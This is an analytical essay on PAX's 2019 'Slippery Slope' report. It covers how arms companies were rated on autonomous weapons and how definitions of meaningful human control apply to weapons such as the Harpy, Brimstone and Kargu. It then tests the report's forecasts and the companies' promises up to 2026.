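# PAX's "Slippery Slope" (2019): arms companies and increasingly autonomous weapons

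## What the report is and the terms it depends on

Frank Slijper's *Slippery Slope* (2019) is a report on arms companies and autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets by themselves. PAX, a peace organisation from Utrecht in the Netherlands, published it. PAX co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a treaty against such weapons and had 129 member organisations in 60 countries in late 2019. The report therefore comes from one side of the debate, though it is fairly careful. Slijper worked from company websites and the military press, and declined to judge how much control any particular weapon leaves to humans because makers do not publish enough to tell.

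PAX published the report in the week of 11 November 2019, when the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were holding their annual meeting in Geneva. States had discussed autonomous weapons under this treaty since 2014, and they decide there by consensus. In *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*, an opinion piece for the news agency IPS, PAX urged them to agree on new law while they could still prevent such weapons. That November, the states instead adopted a list of eleven guiding principles. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states agreed autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but still disagreed on whether they needed more regulation.

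*Slippery Slope* is one of four reports in PAX's "Reprogramming War" series, each about a group that could help build autonomous weapons. *State of AI* (May 2019) covers governments, and *Don't be Evil?* (August 2019) covers technology companies. *Slippery Slope* came next and covers arms producers. The remaining report is on universities and research institutes.

Slijper argues that each new product automates more of the work of fighting, and that more companies in more countries are making such products for use in the air, on land and at sea. Without new international law, he argues, humans may eventually have no meaningful part in the decision to attack. "We are dangerously close to crossing the line to lethal autonomous weapons," Slijper said when PAX announced the report. Of the 50 arms producers surveyed, PAX rated 30 "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice".

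### The terms

Whether anyone had crossed that line in 2019 depends on the definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Slijper defines them as weapons that "can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control", but elsewhere in the report describes them as attacking "without human intervention" or killing "without any direct human involvement". These are different tests. Suppose a soldier sends a weapon to search an empty stretch of desert for tanks and then leaves it alone. The weapon attacks without intervention, but one can still argue that the soldier controlled what happened.

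Governments do not agree on the test either. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a technical survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on which Slijper relies heavily, compares the rival definitions. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross both consider a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets with no further human action. Britain's definition is much stricter. It requires a weapon to understand its commanders' general intent and work out its own course of action, which no weapon discussed below can do.

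"Increasingly autonomous weapon" is a far looser term. Slijper uses it for weapons in which machines do more than they used to, whether or not a person still decides on the attack. Slijper includes Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray, whose main job is to refuel other aircraft in flight, because an armed version could follow. Growth in this broad class is easy to document, but it is weaker evidence than growth in lethal autonomous weapons would be.

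PAX's definition depends mainly on the phrase "meaningful human control". The NGO Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). It means roughly that a person must understand what the weapon is about to attack and have real power over whether it does. Nobody has settled how much understanding or power is required, and Slijper concedes that it is often unclear what sufficient control entails. The United States dislikes the term. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the American reasoning that an operator who controls every part of a weapon, but reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strike it recommends, is exercising little judgment. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note that the CCW's expert group removed "human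 control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at American insistence.

A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until somebody approves. With a human *on the loop*, it can attack unless somebody stops it. *Out of the loop* means that nobody is in a position to intervene. These terms are more precise than "meaningful", but they don't describe how much control the person has, and the American button-presser, who is in the loop, may control very little.

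Engineers often use "automated" and "autonomous" for degrees of sophistication. An automated machine follows fixed rules and is predictable to anyone who knows them, while an autonomous one chooses among courses of action. PAX instead bases the distinction on human control. Slijper (2017), in *Where to draw the line*, an earlier PAX paper that already used the phrase "slippery slope", calls a weapon automated when a person keeps meaningful control of its critical functions, and autonomous when no one does. The critical functions are identifying a target, selecting it and applying force to it. Under these definitions, whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun (2025) make a similar point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, where they write that autonomous weapons need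 no AI and that some people count landmines among them.

PAX's focus on critical functions also explains why it does not oppose all military AI. Slijper writes that military AI is not necessarily problematic when it handles take-off and landing, navigation or refuelling. These tasks don't involve deciding whom to kill, and the rules about sparing civilians apply to the attack. States meeting in Geneva in 2019 also generally agreed to concentrate on the selection and engagement of targets. In practice, though, these functions are harder to separate. Better navigation lets a weapon travel where enemy jamming cuts the radio link, and there it can attack only on its own.

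### Four weapons

THeMIS is a tracked ground vehicle made by the Estonian company Milrem. In 2019 two soldiers operated it by remote control, within sight and from at most 100 metres away. Milrem told PAX that its work on autonomy only allowed the vehicle to drive between waypoints and avoid obstacles, and that it could not target anything by itself. On its own, the vehicle falls outside the definition. But THeMIS is also a platform for other companies' weapons, and that year the European missile maker MBDA unveiled a plan to mount six Brimstone missiles on it. Brimstone can find its own targets, as discussed below, so one could learn little about the combination from an assurance about how the vehicle drives.

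The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area, finds a target there and destroys it by crashing into it. The Harpy is designed to attack enemy radar. After launch from the ground, it flies to an area its operators chose beforehand, turns on a seeker that detects radar signals, and dives on a radar it has found without anyone approving that particular target. It has a 15-kilogram warhead and can fly for up to nine hours. IAI advertises it as a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon, and SIPRI agrees that it "operates in complete autonomy".

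IAI's Harop is a development of the Harpy with six hours' flying time and a range of 1,000 kilometres. Slijper describes it as attacking with a "man in the loop", citing as evidence that a soldier can abort the attack. That is a generous reading, since the power to abort defines a human *on* the loop. It also omits the Harop's fully autonomous mode, which, according to SIPRI, is apparently reserved for attacks on air defences and makes it behave much like a Harpy. When Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in April 2016, hitting a bus full of volunteers among other targets, its operators reportedly kept a person in the loop. The Harop's classification therefore depends on the mode the customer selects, not on the weapon's design alone, which is awkward for a campaign that asks manufacturers to give undertakings about their products.

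The Dual-Mode Brimstone is a British air-launched anti-vehicle missile. In its self-guiding mode, the crew gives it an area to search and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles. The missile flies there, scans the ground with radar and attacks a target that matches the assigned type. Slijper quotes SIPRI's judgement that it "does not include a human-in-the-loop mode". SIPRI adds in the next sentence, which Slijper leaves out, that an operator can guide the missile with an external laser and so take control if needed.

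The omission matters because the laser is why the missile is called "Dual-Mode". The Royal Air Force had wanted a weapon that could find and attack massed Soviet tanks unaided, and the original Brimstone, with radar only, entered service in 2005. By then British aircraft were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan, among civilians. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, so the self-guiding missile was unusable. FlightGlobal likewise describes the new seeker as a way to add a "man-in-the-loop" function, so in this case, at least, human control increased. The air force urgently requested laser guidance in 2007, and the Dual-Mode version entered service in December 2008, according to the Washington think tank CSIS.

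The older fire-and-forget mode remained in use. In September 2011, after NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha in Libya, British Tornados fired a salvo of about two dozen Brimstones, each guided by radar to a separate vehicle. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), a data sheet for buyers, still lists a fire-and-forget mode alongside two that use the laser. The radar's reliability depends on what else is in the area. It can reportedly reject buses and cars when the assigned target is armour, but Defense Media Network points out that it can barely distinguish a school bus from a pickup truck full of insurgents. This makes it useless against a pickup in a town, though the limitation is tolerable when the target is a tank column in the desert.

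### Where the line lies

If the test is whether a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention, the industry had long since crossed the threshold that Slijper feared it was about to cross. China bought the Harpy in the 1990s, and Brimstone had been in service for 14 years when PAX gave its warning. Defensive weapons support the same conclusion. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), advice from two official Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, lists the Goalkeeper naval gun and the Patriot missile as largely automatic weapons, with a certain degree of autonomy, that armed forces had used for many years.

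Slijper acknowledges in the introduction that some of the weapons in the report had been in use for years "without causing major legal or ethical issues", but sees a danger in the trend toward greater autonomy. In the IPS piece, PAX wrote of Brimstone and the Polish Warmate drone that "right now these weapons are under human control". For a Brimstone in its self-guiding mode, that is true only if choosing the area and the type of target counts as control.

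PAX could avoid the difficulty by objecting only to weapons that target people, since a Harpy attacks radars and a Brimstone attacks vehicles. Slijper does write of an algorithm deciding "to kill humans". But the formal definition covers "individual targets" of any kind, radars and tanks usually have crews, and when the distinction between people and equipment came up in Geneva in 2019, Ireland and others thought it irrelevant. PAX could instead accept that the people who launch a Harpy control it through the limits they set beforehand. The line would then be a matter of degree, depending on the size of the area, the number of hours, and how distinctive the target is. SIPRI proposed in 2017 that diplomats examine loitering munitions as a case, varying the nature and complexity of the area, the loitering time, and the operator's command over the weapon while it loiters. AIV and CAVV (2021)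 still separated semi-autonomous weapons, which leave people some control, from fully autonomous ones, although the states in the CCW had by then agreed that autonomy is a spectrum on which a clear dividing line is hard to find.

### The case for and against

PAX's main objection is moral. Slijper argued in 2017 that "a machine should never make life-or-death decisions" because delegating them violates human dignity. Better technology could not resolve this objection. The legal objections depend more on evidence. The law of war requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and Slijper cites experts who doubt that machines can do either. It is also unclear who would be held responsible if a machine killed unlawfully.

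The report also objects to autonomous weapons on security grounds. Because they react faster than people, they could escalate a conflict before anyone intervenes, and governments that risk no soldiers may go to war more readily. The weapons need no rare materials, so they could become cheap and reach terrorists or warlords. The Turkish Kargu drone is one of the small models that worried PAX. Slijper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that if each weapon needs an operator, the number of operators limits the size of an attack. Without operators, a few people can launch as many weapons as they can buy. Russell's argument concerns the mass killing of people, so it is a weak objection to a missile that recognises only tanks.

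Russia and the United States argued in the CCW that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law of war, for instance by applying force more precisely. Russia also wanted the talks to cover future weapons with advanced AI and exclude existing weapons. Others argue that control can come before the attack. Some lawyers hold that even a sentry gun firing with no human in the loop would be lawful in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where one can reasonably assume that there are no civilians and that force would be proportionate. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" because it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit their abilities to satisfy a control requirement. It also describes successfully deployed, fully autonomous weapons as hard to find. This is difficult to reconcile with the Harpy unless "fully"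 means much more than attacking without human help.

The idea of prior control is persuasive for the Libyan salvo, because NATO had already found the vehicles and the missiles had only a short flight to reach them. It is much less persuasive for a weapon that searches for hours. A Harpy's operators may have checked the area carefully before launch, but a radar may have moved next to a hospital by the ninth hour, and no one will check again before the weapon dives at the radar.

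## How fifty companies were rated, and what became of their promises

Slijper picked the 50 companies in three steps. The first twelve, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Airbus, ranked among the 20 largest arms producers on the lists of both SIPRI and the trade paper Defense News. Slijper next searched the rest of the two top-100 lists for companies working on unmanned systems or increasingly autonomous weapons, and then added about a dozen smaller companies with relevant niche products. Roughly three-quarters of the companies were therefore chosen for their work in this area, so the results do not represent the arms industry as a whole.

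PAX asked each company whether it was currently researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. It also asked whether the company had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons and, if not, why not. The questionnaire included PAX's definition, which contained the words "without meaningful human control", but did not explain what makes control meaningful, so each company could answer by its own standard.

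Slijper then applied three criteria: whether a company develops technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it works on increasingly autonomous weapons, and whether it has committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. A company was rated "high concern" if it worked on relevant technology, appeared to have no policy and gave PAX no meaningful answer. A company had to send PAX a clear position or policy on keeping a human in the loop to be rated "best practice". "Medium concern" went both to companies that worked on relevant technology but explained how they kept humans in control, and to companies that had not answered but, as far as PAX knew, did no such work.

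Eleven companies replied, but only eight answered the questions. IAI, the maker of the Harpy, declined to take part, and Elbit, another Israeli company, said it could not add to what it had already published. PAX rated four of the eight "best practice": Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia, QinetiQ of Britain and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo. It rated the other four "medium concern": BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, Singapore's ST Engineering and France's Thales.

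| Rating | Answered the questions | Did not answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium concern | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| High concern | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 42 | 50 |

Every company that answered avoided the worst rating, and no company could get the best one without answering.

### Dangerous weapons or unanswered letters

When it announced the report, PAX accurately said that it rated companies by their commitment not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The criteria about technology and products separate few of the companies, because Slijper had chosen most of them for their work in those areas, so the ratings depend almost entirely on the commitment. But "high concern" sounds like a judgment of what a company builds, and Slijper had declined to judge how autonomous any particular weapon was.

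Brimstone, the British missile that can search an area for its own targets, appears under all three of PAX's ratings. PAX did not survey its maker, MBDA, but it did survey MBDA's three owners, and Slijper lists the missile under each of them. Leonardo was rated "best practice" and BAE "medium concern". Airbus gave no statement. *DroneWatch* (2019), from the German defence blog Augen geradeaus!, reported that PAX's colour-coded table marked Brimstone as "high concern", which can only refer to the entry for Airbus. PAX was rating companies, not missiles, and each owner makes other things. Still, SIPRI considered Brimstone the only guided munition in service that selected its own targets, so it was as good a reason as any to worry about the owners, and it applied equally to all three.

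Leonardo's "best practice" rating is hard to defend even on PAX's terms. The rating required a position on keeping the human *in* the loop, but Leonardo wrote that its position was in line with the standards of both "Human-On-The-Loop" and "Human-In-The-Loop", so it also accepted the looser standard. Under a second definition, in the key to the table, a company that explains how it ensures human control but also works on relevant technology belongs in "medium concern". Leonardo seems to fit that description, since it part-owns the maker of Brimstone.

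Some ratings further down the table are similarly odd. Northrop Grumman told PAX that it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and had no policy specifically covering them. Its listed products include the X-47B, an experimental strike drone, and technology for swarms. PAX rated it "medium concern". Boeing did not answer, and PAX rated it "high concern", although the examples listed for it are the MQ-25 refuelling aircraft, a floating sensor platform and an unmanned submarine. Boeing had other projects, including a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, but it would be difficult to show from Slijper's evidence that Boeing was more dangerous than Northrop Grumman.

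The German arms producer Rheinmetall gave no statement, yet PAX rated it "medium concern". Under the rules, a company that gave no statement should get this rating only if PAX knew of no relevant work. But Slijper describes Rheinmetall's Mission Master, a ground vehicle that can carry rocket launchers or loitering munitions, and cites a report that the company wanted it to operate in swarms. Augen geradeaus! took the rating to mean that Rheinmetall had explained to PAX how it ensures human control. The mistake was easy to make because PAX used the same colour for companies that had given an explanation and those that had not.

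The ratings also depend on which companies answer letters from European NGOs. Northrop Grumman was the only one of 16 American companies to reply at all, while six of the 15 European companies outside Russia answered the questions. All four "best practice" companies are European. Slijper reports that emails to four of the largest Chinese producers bounced. One of these, the state-owned CASC, makes loitering munitions and was rated "high concern". The rating follows from the rules, because CASC had no policy that PAX could find, but CASC did not refuse to answer the questions, since it never received them. Two other Chinese companies, AVIC and Yunzhou, had working addresses and did not reply.

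Statements that companies made outside the survey seem to have had little effect on their ratings. The table has no statement for UVision, an Israeli maker of loitering munitions, or for DefendTex, an Australian company with a small grenade-carrying drone. But Slijper quotes executives of both companies promising human control. The head of UVision's American subsidiary said of its weapons, "there is a man in the loop at all times". Such remarks are at least partly sales talk, but so are some of the survey replies.

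PAX can reasonably defend rating companies on their public commitments, because outsiders cannot inspect the software in a missile and much of what they would need to know is secret. They can, however, read a public commitment and hold a company to it. Slijper argues that each company that speaks out also strengthens the norm that humans should control the selection and attack of targets, and a rating that rewards speaking out gives companies a reason to do so. PAX had used the same approach three months earlier in its survey of 50 technology companies. Klare (2019) explains in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* that "high concern" in that survey meant that a company did relevant military work and refused to answer. PAX gave 21 companies that rating, including Amazon and Microsoft.

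The weakness of this defence is that, as Slijper noticed, arms companies that had for years used "autonomous" as a selling point began to rewrite their websites once autonomous weapons became controversial. Many now mention a "human in the loop". Lockheed Martin, for example, called its LRASM anti-ship missile "autonomous" until 2014. The Pentagon maintained that the missile was only semi-autonomous, but how it selects targets was classified. A rating based on companies' statements will record an improvement if a norm changes how companies describe their weapons, even if the weapons stay the same.

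### What the companies promised in 2019

QinetiQ had the firmest procedure. Its ethics committee wrote the policy and its main board approved it. The policy prohibits developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". The company added that only trained military personnel could make targeting and firing decisions for its armed robot, Titan. Arquus told PAX that a weapon should always be under meaningful human control and could never "autonomously open fire".

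Both companies were thinking of vehicles with guns. Read literally, a ban on *firing* without a human does not cover a missile that a person launches and that then picks its own target, as Brimstone and the Harpy do. Arquus also requires meaningful human control, which closes this gap if it is clear what that phrase means.

BAE's wording became weaker. In 2018, it told the German organisation Facing Finance that there should always be a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. A year later, it told PAX that it supported its customers' view that "there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper remarks that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control". An aircraft crew that assigns Brimstone an area and a type of target has certainly provided input. Supporting its customers' view also leaves open what BAE would do if they changed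 their minds. BAE may have intended no change. Its chairman, Roger Carr, had called autonomous weapons "fundamentally wrong", and on its website BAE still described humans as remaining in control, though mainly of "the big strategic decisions".

BAE and Leonardo both said they were not developing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. Both part-owned MBDA, which makes Brimstone, so they could say this honestly only if they thought the crews using the missile had meaningful control of it. That is a respectable position, for the reasons given above about the tank column in Libya. But it also means a company could answer "no" to PAX's main question while sharing in the production of a missile that PAX presented as a cause for concern.

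Thales and ST Engineering were vaguer. Patrice Caine, the head of Thales, had told journalists in January 2019 that "it's not that difficult to say no to killer robots". In its reply to PAX, Thales wrote about transparent, understandable and ethical AI in general and promised a charter. ST Engineering answered that it was not making lethal autonomous weapons and that it complied with Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore had signed. No treaty banned these weapons, so complying with treaties did not commit the company to any specific limits on them.

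### How the promises fared

Google made the most prominent promise in PAX's surveys, not to develop AI for weapons, and withdrew it in February 2025. PAX rated Google and six other technology companies "best practice" in August 2019. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret video images, and the company then let the contract lapse and made the promise. Clingendael Spectator's *Don’t Be Evil*, an article presenting PAX's findings, describes this as one of the steps companies should take, and adds that Google had reviewed more than 100 projects under its new principles. Google had met most of PAX's recommendations, including a public commitment and internal review, but these did not stop it from removing the promise from its principles.

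Milrem is the most instructive case among the arms producers because it was a small company with a clear position, and since 2019 it has gained a new owner, new partners and a much larger market. In 2023, EDGE Group, an arms and technology group from the United Arab Emirates, bought a majority stake. EDGE Group's *EDGE takes a majority controlling share* describes the purchase as the largest foreign investment in Estonia's growing defence industry. According to Sprenger's *EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm* (2023), the purchase surprised officials in Brussels, who examined what it would mean for joint European defence projects.

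Milrem Robotics' promise survived the takeover, at least on paper. In May 2024, the company's website still carried its *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions*. The policy bars Milrem from developing anything that can fire without meaningful human control. In it, Milrem also says it demands that its staff, clients and partners commit to this principle. In some ways, this goes further than Milrem did in 2019, when it told PAX only that it chose partners who shared its values.

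Milrem's most useful statement in 2019 was that its work on autonomy was only for driving, which an engineer could check. The written policy contains no such limit. It would allow Milrem to work on software that finds and tracks targets as long as human control remained "meaningful", a word it does not define. The policy also does not mention an ethics committee, which PAX recommended and QinetiQ had. It expressly requires a commitment from some parties, but not from Milrem's new owner.

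Meanwhile, Milrem has found buyers for the vehicle. Sprenger (2026), in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, reports that a factory in the Netherlands has built its first THeMIS for the Dutch government, which has pledged more than 100 of them. In October 2026, Milrem signed a cooperation agreement with the Australian arm of Hanwha, which had bought a THeMIS, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026). Hanwha, a South Korean company, gave PAX no statement in 2019. Slijper's table lists the SGR-1A sentry robot and a ground vehicle that can carry a machine gun among its products. Milrem's policy requires it to demand a commitment to human control from such a partner, but not to publish what the partner agreed to. None of this shows that Milrem has broken its word, but much now depends on agreements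 that nobody outside the companies can read.

PAX can point to Rheinmetall as evidence that the norm has spread. At the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris in June 2026, its chief executive, Armin Papperger, called for global rules to ensure that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions, and compared them to the rules on nuclear weapons, according to OECD's *Rheinmetall CEO Calls for Ban on Autonomous AI Weapons* (2026). Germany's main industry association, the BDI, had already asked the German government in early 2019 to work for a binding ban on systems that leave the final decision to use a weapon against humans to a machine. But a call for rules is weaker than a promise, because it commits the company to nothing until the rules exist, and then they bind its competitors too. That probably appeals to arms producers that would like to avoid these weapons but fear losing business to rivals.

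### Writing the limit into the contract

PAX wanted companies to do more than make declarations. Slijper recommended that they have an ethics committee assess each new project, design meaningful human control into their weapons, and let employees discuss their concerns openly. The recommendation with the most legal force was to add a clause to contracts, above all those with defence ministries and other arms producers, forbidding the use of the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Clingendael Spectator gives the example of VisionLabs, a Russian pattern-recognition company, which told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built.

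A company with many civilian customers can insist on such a clause. An arms producer usually sells to governments, which normally set the conditions. DefendTex's chief executive, Travis Reddy, explained the human role in the company's drone by saying that the buyer, the Australian defence ministry, "has very strict rules around any use of autonomy". PAX's advice, by contrast, is meant for cases where the seller wants a limit and the buyer does not.

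That case arose in 2026, though with an AI company and not an arms producer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This doesn't quite follow, since a government can object to a supplier setting the rules and still have rules of its own. Because Anthropic insisted on its limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability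 to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic kept to its limits, so a supplier can do what PAX advised, but it could not make the Pentagon accept them. An arms producer would probably find it harder even to try, because it has few customers other than governments.

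## The argument that human control would slip away, tested on the weapons

PAX wanted promises from companies because it expected human control to disappear gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. Slijper does not set the argument out in steps, but it has four premises:

1. More companies in more countries are building increasingly autonomous weapons.
2. Machines take over one function after another, so the human role shrinks without any single decision to remove it.
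3. The last step, from finding a target to attacking it unaided, is small and possible with existing technology.
4. Without a ban, competition will push some producer to take that step.

The argument that human control would slip away is a claim about causes. A vehicle that steers itself and a weapon that picks its own victims both involve autonomy, but that doesn't mean one leads to the other. Something has to push armed forces from each stage to the next. Slijper mentions that they want faster reactions, fewer soldiers in danger, and weapons that keep working where remote control is impossible. Each of these motives favours a little more automation with every redesign of a weapon. The last premise relies on an arms race in which "less responsible companies" go first. The premises about producers and competition concern companies and governments, but one can test the other two on the weapons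 themselves.

### The forecasts

Slijper gives few dates and no numerical probabilities, and claims that use words like "may" and "soon" are hard to refute. The three dated expectations in the table come from the US Air Force's research laboratory, an engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, and the American general Mark Milley.

| Forecast | What would make it true | Outcome by December 2026 |
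|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions are "just one step away" from operating without meaningful human control | One that can choose and attack a target unaided | Already true in 2019, if that ability is enough |
| The Kargu "may very soon cross the threshold" | A documented attack on a target it chose itself, within a year or two | Not shown |
| Small, cheap loitering munitions with advanced AI may reach non-state groups | A group that has them | True of the munitions, not shown for the AI |
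| Better defences against drones "will likely further boost swarming" | Armed drones that coordinate attacks among themselves | True in exercises and, on a small scale, in Ukraine |
| Skyborg could be operational within five years of its start in 2018 | In service by about 2023 | False |
| A fully autonomous Black Hawk flight in 2020 | A flight that year with no pilot in control | Late: first flight with nobody aboard in February 2022 |
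| Robotics will "change ground combat fundamentally" in 10 to 15 years | A fundamental change by about 2034 | Open |

The forecasts that gave dates for aircraft were too optimistic. Skyborg was to be an "AI brain" for an uncrewed combat aircraft. The US Air Force first flew the software in 2021, on a drone made by Kratos, and later continued the work in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, whose first prototypes flew in 2025. Boeing's competing design, now called the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, was also in Slijper's survey. It first used a weapon against a ground target only recently, according to Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Uses Guided Bomb Against Ground Target* (2026). But these delays are weak evidence about human control over attacks, because they mostly concern flying, which Slijper considers an acceptable use of autonomy.

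Ground robots have developed even more slowly, as Slijper expected, because navigation on land is so difficult. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE had tested AI navigation for ground robots in combat, and called it the world's first AI-controlled mission of this kind. If so, it came seven years after Slijper's report. The AI drove the robot but did not choose its targets.

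The forecast about non-state groups was partly out of date when PAX published it, since the Houthis in Yemen were already attacking with explosive drones, though it is much harder to show that such a group has a drone that selects its own targets. The forecast also depends on price, which varied widely. Slijper reports that Poland paid an estimated $28 million for 1,000 Warmates, or $28,000 each, and that the Australian company DefendTex was aiming for about $500 per drone.

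Swarms have advanced further. Ukrainian units have used software that lets a few drones coordinate a strike among themselves after people have chosen the target. These swarms are far smaller than the 250 drones and ground robots that one American research programme was aiming for in 2019.

### One function at a time

Slijper's best evidence for the second premise comes from comparing products that together covered every part of an attack except the decision to make it. In 2019, General Atomics was preparing to test software that would let a Reaper drone search a large area, identify preset types of target and report where they were. DefendTex said that its drone could recognise the radar profile of a T-72 tank and follow it. The Polish Warmate needed an operator to indicate the target, but could then carry out the attack on its own.

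Armed forces can reverse the trend towards less human control, however. Britain gave people more control over Brimstone because of rules of engagement, and the US Navy dropped its plan for a carrier-based strike drone and ordered the MQ-25 refuelling aircraft instead.

The idea that nobody decides to give up control also needs qualifying. Lockheed Martin described its work on uncrewed aircraft as "dialable autonomy". The settings range from the operator flying the aircraft directly to the aircraft working out how to complete the mission and asking for clearance. With such a weapon, somebody decides how much control to keep, but that person may be an officer under fire, and the public may never hear of the decision. This danger is different from the one Slijper describes, and manufacturers' promises would do little to prevent it.

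### How small the last step is

Slijper writes that going from identifying targets to destroying them is "a small step that could be achieved with existing technology". Engineers had already taken that step with some weapons. Besides the Harpy, Slijper lists the Orbiter 1K, an Israeli loitering munition designed to attack people and unarmoured vehicles. SIPRI found that, once launched, the munition could locate, track and attack targets completely autonomously, though it also had a human-in-the-loop mode.

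An army may have a weapon that can attack without human approval and still not trust it in battle. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, which few things other than a radar emit. Recognising people from camera images is much harder. In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher at the University of Maryland, gave the example of a machine that mistakes a farmer holding a rake for a soldier with a gun. Letting a weapon attack on its own can require no more programming than removing a request for approval, but the risk of such mistakes makes it a bigger step for an army that cares whom it hits than for one that does not.

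### The Kargu in Libya

PAX came closest to a testable prediction with the Kargu, a small Turkish rotor drone that dives onto its target and explodes. It weighs less than 7 kilograms, has a range of 15 kilometres and can fly for 30 minutes. Its maker, the state-owned company STM, had delivered about 150 to the Turkish armed forces by 2019 and was working on facial recognition. Slijper quotes an STM video in which the company said the Kargu could attack autonomously once someone had entered the target's coordinates. This claim is fairly modest, because a person still chooses the place. PAX went further in its IPS article, writing that the Kargu could fly to preselected coordinates and then select targets by facial recognition.

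In March 2021, the UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya appeared to confirm the warning. According to their *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the government in Tripoli, supported by Turkey, launched an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar on 27 March 2020. Large armed drones or loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel names the Kargu-2 as one of these loitering munitions and classes it as a lethal autonomous weapon. It adds that such weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

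The panel did not write that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time, though many news outlets took its account that way. Its "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a radio link, but not whether anyone had cut the link in a particular attack or whether the software had chosen the target. The panel also does not date any attack by a Kargu. Press reports often give March 2020, when the offensive began, but the panel's list of arms transfers gives 27 May as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2.

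The panel attributes no deaths to the Kargu either. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. James Vincent of The Verge mistakenly applied it to Haftar's forces as a whole in an otherwise careful article, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Turkey denied that the Kargu had attacked on its own. According to the EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator had to press a button and could cancel the attack until the end. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, and added, "we are not there yet". Turkish military sources gave a similar account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), saying that the drones flew to the area by themselves and operators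 on the ground then decided whether to strike. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir, who also denied any autonomous attack, as saying "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", which is hard to reconcile with Güleryüz's statement. Güleryüz, Demir and the military sources all had an obvious interest in the answer.

Outside experts could not settle the matter. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a Kargu had selected its target autonomously and harmed someone. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations did not think the case was groundbreaking, because loitering munitions with a good deal of autonomy were nothing new. The panel's list of transfers supports her point. It includes a Harpy, which certainly chooses its own targets and was identified in April 2020 among the weapons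 for the same side. The headlines were about the Kargu, although the Harpy had apparently reached the same war.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains why more evidence might not have helped. If the Kargu could carry out a whole attack and tell targets apart by subtle features, it would meet most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. If it only locked on to a moving shape and followed it, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. Someone on the ground could not see the difference. The strongest objection to PAX's prediction about the Kargu is therefore that it is unproven.

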